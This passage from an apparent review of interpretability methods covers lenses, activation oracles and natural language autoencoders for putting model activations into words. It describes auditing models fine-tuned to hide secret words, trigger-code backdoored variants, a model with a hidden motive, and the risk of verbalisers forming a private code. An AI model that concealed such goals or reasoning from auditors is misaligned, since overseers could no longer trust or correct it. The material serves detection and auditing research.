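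However, such swaps often fail. Claude gave the answer that fitted the new word in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked least often for number words. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens.

Butlin and colleagues, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, think the paper gives strong evidence that some representations are available for both reports and flexible reasoning. They are less sure that these form a single system. Separate mechanisms might produce these representations, and the J-lens would group them together because they all promote words. Butlin and colleagues also expect any real workspace to differ from the J-space, since a vocabulary may have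 separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for "sheepdog". Gurnee and colleagues themselves call the lens approximate and incomplete.

The low reporting rate for the remainder is some evidence that the lens misses little of what Claude can report about concepts with one-word names. It is much weaker evidence about concepts that take a phrase to express.

### Attempts on other models

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers it well established that some kind of working memory exists. He and two collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from just 25 passages. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the tests on multilingual text and typing errors gave results similar to Anthropic's.

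The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the set-up had mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the hidden step worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda's explanation is that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions, so changing one partly changes the other. This is similar to the objection about "spider" and "8", which could be answered from the order of the layers for Claude but not for Qwen.

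*J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports worse results on a much smaller model from 2019. The logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested, and using 150 passages instead of 30 barely helped. If the measure is next-token prediction, this fits Anthropic's finding that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at that task. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse where, in theory, it should do better. Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and don't know whether small ones have a similar J-space.

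The J-lens also reads only the residual stream. Some newer models keep a separate memory that they update as they process input, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the method to Mamba, one family of these models. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studied a robot-control model that writes a plan and then produces movements. The researchers kept the written plan fixed and copied in the memory from a prompt that named the opposite side. The memory accounted for 0.97 of the change in the movements, compared with 0.10 for the stored attention data.

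A J-lens adapted to this memory ranked the side named in the prompt above the other side in 60–85 of 150 cases, compared with 75 expected from guessing. The memory clearly affected the robot's actions. The lens did not reveal the memory's contents, but a better method might.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can only return single tokens. When Claude reads emails it could use for blackmail, the lens shows "black", so a person has to guess the rest.

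Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before it. They averaged the activations at the end of the passages for each word w to get μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average for all words, Σ records how the entries of the activations vary together, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot whatever the next word is. The template lens reads "blackmail" as a whole. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the first fragments of the names could not do. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the answer too early, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

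The oracle lens removes that last restriction by training a model to propose phrases whose vectors add up to the activation. On faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug far better than a list of single words would.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents Concept Lens, a method that requires less computation. It takes words from the J-lens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them, so that "black" may become "black hole". It then places each candidate in a fixed, unrelated passage and compares the activations there with the original one. In tests with 2,400 prompts on each of five open models, the hidden concept ranked in the top ten 36.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Taking the first tokens from a related method, the R-lens, instead of the J-lens raised the Concept Lens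 result to 54.5%.

Most failures happened because the right phrase never became a candidate. When the researchers added it themselves, it reached the top ten in 80.2–98.8% of cases, depending on the model. The model has access to the original prompt when it proposes phrases, so it can infer some of them from the text alone. Evidence that the concept was in the activation therefore has to come from comparing the phrases with the activation.

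In one example, a model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens showed "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the other.

The representations a lens can show also depend on the language of the tokens. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's group found that these appear after ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose. When they steered against these tokens, Qwen recognised puns and poems less often. For example, it missed the pun in "a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and praised the nutritional value of eggs. The results are preliminary, and removing the tokens' directions without steering against them had little effect. Nanda suspects that models trained mainly on English have similar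 representations that a single-token lens cannot show.

### Representations without a human word

Some representations might not correspond to any phrase, however long. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. This is a stronger claim than saying that a language lacks a word. English doesn't have separate basic words for light and dark blue, as Russian does, but English speakers can still see the difference and describe it.

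Part of their argument is mathematical. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could number all possible descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If activations vary continuously, there are too many ways of grouping them to number like this, so most groupings have no description.

Real computers, however, store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has only finitely many possible activations. Any way of dividing them into groups can therefore be described, if only by an impractically long list. In practice, a model could still use a distinction that has no description short enough for a person to understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models contain such distinctions is an open empirical question.

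The J-lens would not settle the question, because it returns the best-scoring tokens even when they fit badly. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get lists of words they can't make sense of. They don't know whether these lists come from noise in the averaging, from concepts that need several tokens, or from content they fail to recognise.

Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers can study a representation before they can interpret it. They can record when a pattern appears, change it and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. This could establish that the model uses the pattern, even if neither people nor the model could describe what it stands for.

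## How a model can be trained to translate activations into text

The J-lens and its extensions describe an activation with words or short phrases, whereas a verbaliser can write whole sentences about it. Training a verbaliser in the usual way would require many activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody knows the correct description of an arbitrary activation. Researchers have therefore used substitutes, such as questions whose answers they already know or a score that doesn't require a correct description.

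### Patching an activation into a prompt

The simplest method involves no training. Two groups published versions of it in 2024, called SelfIE and Patchscopes. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers run a model on some text and copy an activation h from a middle layer. They then give the same model a second prompt that asks for the meaning of a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's vector with α · h, where α is a scaling factor. The model continues the prompt as though the activation were a word.

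An activation has as many entries as a token's vector, so it fits into the slot. But the model never received middle-layer activations there during training, and the results are unreliable. The best α varies between activations, and a slightly wrong value can produce fluent text unrelated to the activation.

Pepper and colleagues measured how often this happens. They used Lindsey's subtraction method to make concept directions for almost 50,000 Wikipedia topics, and counted a description as correct if it was closer to the right topic than to any other. Untrained patching succeeded for 1.3% of the topics tested, with six attempts per topic using different sizes of the direction.

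### Answering questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) replaced the untrained reader with a verbaliser trained on questions whose answers follow from the target's instructions.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a verbaliser that could also answer questions quite unlike those in its training data. They call such a model an activation oracle. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the target's activations, v, to the vector h at each placeholder:

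new vector = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The added vector always has the same length as h, so nobody has to search for a suitable α.

Some of the training examples came from *LatentQA*, and others were yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review is positive. In the largest group, the oracle received the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write the tokens just before or after them. These examples needed no labels because they can be made from any text. Training on about a million examples took 10 GPU-hours for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights.

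The hardest tests used models fine-tuned to withhold information. In one, the targets were 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word (the paper's example is "tree") without stating it. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model. It named the secret word 21% of the time when the prompts did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. However, in one of the three tests of this kind, a method that used only the target's outputs did better than the oracle.

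A second test used facts about 100 invented people. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on these facts, gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food. For open models, the oracle answered such questions correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained patching. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was correct 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the oracle could not have found the answers by inferring what the prompt said, because the facts were only in the fine-tuned models' weights.

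Oracles tend to answer whether or not the activations contain the information needed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the *LatentQA* data. Many of its questions are about details of a long prompt that probably cannot be recovered from the activations, so training on them rewards guessing. For their own dataset, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

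Changing only this dataset raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 means chance. The score reached 0.435 when they also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers, trained the oracle on text that the target had generated, and strengthened the injection. The improved oracle's answers still often contain made-up details, but repeated sampling can filter out many of them. In the secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer.

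Some apparent failures came from how answers were scored. In a test of whether a target was being sycophantic, the original oracle was right exactly half the time because it usually answered "No". But its score for "Yes" was higher when "Yes" was correct. Ranking the cases by the difference between its "Yes" and "No" scores gave 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Training on the results of experiments

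In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took the correct answers from experiments on the target model's internals. The first task was to describe features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each feature already had a label, such as "city names", based on the texts that activate it most.

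The second task was to predict the result of an intervention. Given "Paris is the capital of", the target answers "France". If researchers replace one of the target's activations with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of", the answer may change to "Italy", and the explainer had to predict whether it would. For the third task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict how the target's answer would change if the hint were removed.

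For each task, they trained both a copy of the target model and a different model to explain the target. For features, the target was Llama 3.1 8B and the different model was Qwen3-8B. For the other two tasks, the roles were reversed.

| Task | Copy of the target | Different model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features (judge's score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
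| Predicting an intervention (exactly right) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Predicting the effect of a hint (exactly right) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. The copy also learned faster. With less than 1% of the feature data, it reached 71–89% of its final scores on four measures, while the different model reached 24–66% of its final scores.

For the feature task, though, the advantage may come more from the vectors being in a familiar format than from self-knowledge. Llama 3 8B, an earlier and closely related model, described the features of Llama 3.1 as well as Llama 3.1 did. A larger Llama with 70 billion weights scored 63.9 when it learned to read the smaller model's vectors from scratch, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained a table to convert one model's activations into the other's.

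*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) offers similar evidence. It uses adapters trained to convert the activations of various models into a form that a single verbaliser can read. For activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a Qwen verbaliser half the size did almost as well as Llama itself (0.274 against 0.286 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer). But most of the questions were about the text that the target model had read, and answering them may require less knowledge of how that model works.

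For hints, the explainer received only text, so a difference in format can't explain that result. However, the copy could have simulated itself by silently answering the question with and without the hint.

Pepper and colleagues used labels like these to train an adapter and left the model itself unchanged. Their smallest useful adapter converts an activation h into

f(h) = α · h + b

where training sets the number α and the vector b. For Llama 3.1 8B this means 4,097 trained numbers. In the Wikipedia test, it raised the success rate from 1.3% to 79.4%, and an adapter with nearly 17 million numbers reached 93.7%. When the prompt asked about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", the larger adapter led the model to describe backpropagation, a word that the prompt did not contain.

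For adapters trained on feature labels instead, adding b accounted for about 85% of the total improvement in predicting the labels. Since b is the same for every activation, it can't contain information about any specific activation. It probably moves the activation into the range that the model can interpret as a word, and makes the output more like a label in style. The information that distinguishes one Wikipedia topic from another must still come from h. The unmodified model could therefore already interpret many of these vectors, and untrained patching failed largely because it presented them in the wrong form.

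*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes on 12,000 labelled features and compared their descriptions of new features with those features' existing labels. At the earliest layer tested in each model, 19.6% of descriptions from the model with 1 billion weights agreed with the labels, compared with 48.1% from the model with 27 billion. In the larger model, agreement fell to 24.5% at the latest layer tested. The existing labels are guesses based on example texts, so a description that disagrees with them is not always wrong.

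### Training for self-consistency

Pres and colleagues describe training of this kind as a special case of a general objective. Let φ be a function that scores whether a model's description of itself agrees with what the model does. In the capital-city example, φ is 0 if the description explains how the output changes and −1 if it doesn't. Training then maximises

ordinary training objective + λ · average of φ

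where λ sets how much consistency counts. The first term is necessary because a model can be consistent in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict.

Training a model to explain itself can make the correct answers out of date. Li suggests generating new answers continuously or at intervals, or keeping the originals and hoping that the model's behaviour doesn't change much. In their experiments, Li and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the target model fixed and training a copy to explain it, so the copy describes the model as it was before this training.

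### Saying what fine-tuning changed

An auditor often has two versions of a model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, and wants to know what changed. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) created their own examples in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, much as Shenoy and colleagues did for introspection adapters. They fine-tuned 4,760 variants of a model, each to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. One variant answered a question about language models by comparing them to basketball players. The researchers then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of 4,660 variants, made it name its topic.

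On the 100 remaining variants, the answers scored 4.76 on a 5-point scale of similarity to the true topic. The variants' answers when simply asked what they had learned scored 1.21, and another model's guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, so it had not just learned to recognise codes. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise news stories that a variant had learned, and each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task.

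Activation oracles can compare models without special training for the task. Karvonen and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent could typically tell from the oracle's answers what the model had been fine-tuned on, such as risky financial advice. The agent did no better with the oracle than with an earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, but the earlier method needed tuning for each model.

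### Natural language autoencoders

The trained verbalisers described so far all learned mainly from answers that researchers had to know in advance or could read off the surrounding text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead judge a description by whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is text.

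An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description. It consists of the target's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a trained conversion that produces an estimate ĥ. Training tries to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average over many activations of

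‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and the estimate. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − loss / variance

The variance is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. If the loss is 0.3 and the variance is 1.0, the score is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. A reconstructor that returned the mean for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

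Training can't start from plain copies, because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features of the passage that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the passage, so its summaries are guesses about the activation, but training on them is enough to bring the score to about 0.3–0.4.

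After that, the summaries are no longer needed, and the two halves train together by different methods. The reconstructor has a known target, the original activation, so it learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser has no correct text to imitate, so it learns by reinforcement learning. If it writes two descriptions of the same activation and the reconstructor's errors are 0.5 and 0.3, training makes the second description more likely and the first less likely.

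Nothing in the reconstruction loss requires the text to make sense to a person. The two models could develop a private code, and in early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers did produce garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also subtract a penalty from the verbaliser's reward, which grows as its word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In simplified form,

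reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β · (distance from the reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The quality of the writing still declined during training. But paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

The finished NLAs scored 0.6–0.8. The score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, so progress is slow. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours. Training the activation oracle for a Llama model with 70 billion weights took 90 GPU-hours on somewhat faster chips.

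Better reconstruction scores also came with more informative descriptions in five tests on three Claude models, though some gains were small. In one test on Claude Opus 4.6, the accuracy of classification answers based on the descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. But the descriptions contain false details, and researchers disagree about how much a good reconstruction proves.

### A rhyme that changed from "rabbit" to "mouse"

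An NLA can also turn an edited description back into an activation, so researchers can test whether a description matters to the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research had found that a smaller Claude model chose this rhyme before starting the second line. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times.

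The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Using the difference cancels out anything the two reconstructions share, including many of their errors. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and might write "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

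This worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the plan. The Opus NLA may therefore have read a layer where the plan had less influence.

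The direction may have succeeded simply by promoting the word "mouse", which the edited description contained. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the setup was fragile, and the public version of the model did not show the original tendency to give even numbers.

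### Using NLAs to audit and compare models

Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of strange habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with only other tools.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing NLAs can also describe the difference between two models. The paper first uses word analogies to check that the verbalisers can handle sums and differences of activations. Subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give an activation resembling the one for "queen". Across four models, 80–87% of the descriptions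 named the expected word, and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

An NLA for an original model also worked on most lightly fine-tuned versions of it, but failed on a Qwen model with extensive further training on code. The researchers then continued the reinforcement learning on differences between original models and versions with a secret word, adding a bonus whenever the description named the word. The share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen models left out of this training, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B.

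### What each method needs, and what one can ask

| Method | Training data | What a user can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained patching | None | What a single activation means |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers, and ordinary text | Any question about one or more activations |
| Training on experiments | Thousands of labelled results | Questions like those in training, such as what a feature represents |
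| Weight-difference adapter | Thousands of fine-tuned models with known changes | What fine-tuning changed, for one kind of change |
| NLA | Activations from ordinary text, and summaries for the warm start | No specific question, because the NLA writes a general description |

A general description is most useful when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. Its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the answer into English. A person using an oracle would have had to think to ask about Russian, and a "yes" would have been weaker evidence because the question suggests the answer.

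When an auditor knows what to look for, a general description may still be mostly about something else. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had an auditing agent identify what three Qwen models had learned from harmful advice, and graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. It averaged 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 2.67 with an NLA. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually began with remarks about genre and format and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, if at all.

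Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined the two approaches by fine-tuning NLA verbalisers on the *LatentQA* data so that they could answer specific questions. The fine-tuned verbalisers did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 trained only on that data, but longer NLA training did not reliably improve them. Models first trained to write out the tokens before an activation were often about as good, and that training takes much less compute.

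## Whether a translated activation is a true description

A verbaliser that performs well after training on the preceding tokens may mostly be recovering the model's input text. An auditor already has that text and wants to know what the model computed from it. A description can seem to provide this information while only restating the input or getting the details wrong. It can also correctly identify an activation but misdescribe what that activation does.

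### When the text alone would do

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared verbalisers with an ordinary copy of the target model that read the original text instead of the activations. In a typical test, the target model read a text mentioning the United States, and the verbaliser had to name the country's currency from the target's activations. The ordinary copy answered the same question from the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline and a verbaliser trained on the *LatentQA* data both averaged 64% over six kinds of fact. With Ministral 8B, the verbaliser averaged 61% and the baseline 68%.

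Success on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence of privileged access, though the verbaliser might still have used the activations in some deeper way. Li and colleagues next trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from that text. This method matched or beat the verbaliser on four of the six kinds of fact and came within eight percentage points of it on the other two. So the activations retain enough of the text for a verbaliser to recover "United States" and supply "dollar" from its own general knowledge.

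To separate the verbaliser's knowledge from the target model's, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbaliser had never seen. The verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time when people's attributes fitted the stereotypes attached to their names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the shuffled case, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned. When both the names and the attributes were made up, the verbaliser got nothing right, although the target had learned the facts.

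They also reversed the roles, so that the verbaliser had learned the made-up facts and the target had not. A faithful translation should then have contained none of these facts, but the verbaliser's answers matched them 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some answers may have matched by chance, since there were few possible answers.

Later verbalisers do better. Activation oracles, for instance, sometimes stated facts about invented people that only the target had learned. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reply more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They chose properties that help to predict a text but that a chatbot rarely mentions: a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. After removing documents that gave the answer away, they asked Qwen3-8B about each property in 32 wordings, giving it either the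 document or NLA descriptions of several of its own activations. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

The descriptions thus contained information that Qwen had failed to report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would not have needed the activations. The verbaliser had also been trained to describe texts during its warm start, which may have made it better than plain Qwen at identifying such properties. A fairer baseline would be a copy of Qwen with similar training that reads the document itself.

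An auditor usually wants to know why the model behaved as it did, which is harder to establish. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours from real conversations and edited the prompts to find their causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. It wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, and in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the error.

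Opus 4.8 then had to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Adding an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did not help. For Gemma, across all the settings tried, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tools' outputs changed individual predictions, but they misled about as often as they helped. The outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly linked cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

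The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find secrets that researchers trained into a model. An implanted secret word stands out in a description because it is not in the prompt. In the `randomNum` case, however, the cause was in the prompt, and the auditor needed to know what the model had done with it.

### False details

NLA descriptions often contain errors that anyone can find by checking the passage the model read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each with the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that, overall, claims about themes were true 64% of the time, claims naming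 a person or other entity 28%, and claims about details such as quotations 24%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In open models, the rate seems to rise. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that false and unsupported claims increased in three open models as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and 76–93% of the claims failed a strict standard that requires the text to state or imply each claim.

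These descriptions were still informative enough that another model, given only the description and ten candidate continuations of the text, could pick the true one 97–99% of the time. An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how a description can be wrong and still informative. The text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave it first as Kristopher Ellis, then as a name ending in "Scott Gellell", and then as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the description still conveys that the passage was giving someone's real name and that the surname ended in something like "-zell".

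The reconstructor could in principle help to filter out false claims, since a claim that doesn't fit the activation shouldn't improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. Both tendencies were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Across descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred at several positions were more often true.

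Zhang and Turner tested how well an NLA can reconstruct activations when its descriptions are false. They asked Claude to write false summaries for the warm start, then trained the NLA as usual. It scored 0.68 on reconstruction, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. This is partly because the false summaries still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor can recover much of the activation from that word. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor learned to use.

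In another experiment, they ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps. A sentence that appears in every description doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses up space. Training thus seems to remove falsehoods unless they help with reconstruction.

During training, Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Using the judge for the last fifty steps made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague.

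Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead, because the usual one can fail to reward true information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reconstructor has to return one vector of length 1, and its lowest possible average error is

2 − 2 · ‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. If the description reveals that the activation is horizontal, only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) remain. Their average is (0, 0), so the error is 2, exactly as it was without a description. In the new method, called Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the copy is (0.6, 0.5), the original could easily be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and "horizontal" now settles the matter. Flow-NLA reduced the share of false or unsupported claims from 78% to 61% for a Gemma model and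 by 9–12 percentage points for two others, while the descriptions stayed about as informative.

All these measurements concern claims about the input. Researchers have no text they can check to find out whether a model was planning to deceive someone. Bazzani and Mossing instructed their judge to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so their gain in accuracy doesn't extend to the claims that matter most to an auditor.

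### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction could not vouch for such claims even if it were perfect. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of an activation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it in producing the output.
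2. NLA training scores a description by how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
3. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs to know which activation it is. It doesn't need to know what the activation does.
4. A description can settle which activation it is while giving a false account of its role, or none.

A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the account of the activation's role is true. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

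A false claim can even raise the score. Suppose half of all activations come from letters of apology and equal (1, 0), while the other half come from recipes and equal (0, 1). The verbaliser writes "the model is estimating the reader's social class" for every letter and never for a recipe, but the claim is always false. Without a description, the reconstructor's best output is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. Once it has learned that the sentence appears only for letters, it can return (1, 0) when the sentence is present and (0, 1) when it is absent. This reduces the error to zero, the same as the best a true sentence could achieve.

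The third premise is the most open to challenge. The reconstructor starts as a copy of a language model, so it already associates text about social class with particular activations. At first, it would probably reconstruct the wrong activation from the false sentence. This gives true descriptions an initial advantage, but the reconstructor keeps learning, and the NLA that began with false summaries shows that the advantage can be small.

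Dingeto (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, counting a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not it describes what the model goes on to compute.

### What the checks establish

The paraphrase and translation tests check whether the verbaliser and reconstructor have developed a private code. There is little sign of one, since rewording a description makes the reconstruction only slightly worse throughout training. But these tests don't show whether a description is true. The sentence about social class would still be false if translated into French, even though it would be just as useful for picking out letters of apology.

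Steering with edited descriptions, as in the rhyme and reward experiments, is better evidence, because the predicted effect may not occur. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words identify something connected to the model's choice, but doubt that it is a belief about rewards. The activation could instead represent the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and the model would respond to the edit in the same way.

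Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evidence that didn't come from the NLA. In their best-known example, the model replied in Russian to an English prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five transcripts in which the model switched to five different languages. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This pattern led the researchers to the half-translated training examples.

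The faulty data support the NLA's account of where the behaviour came from. But they don't show that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, as the descriptions suggested. The model could have learned to link certain cues with Russian replies without representing anything about the user. Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the NLA contributed. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. Opus 4.1 included faulty data of this kind in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six.

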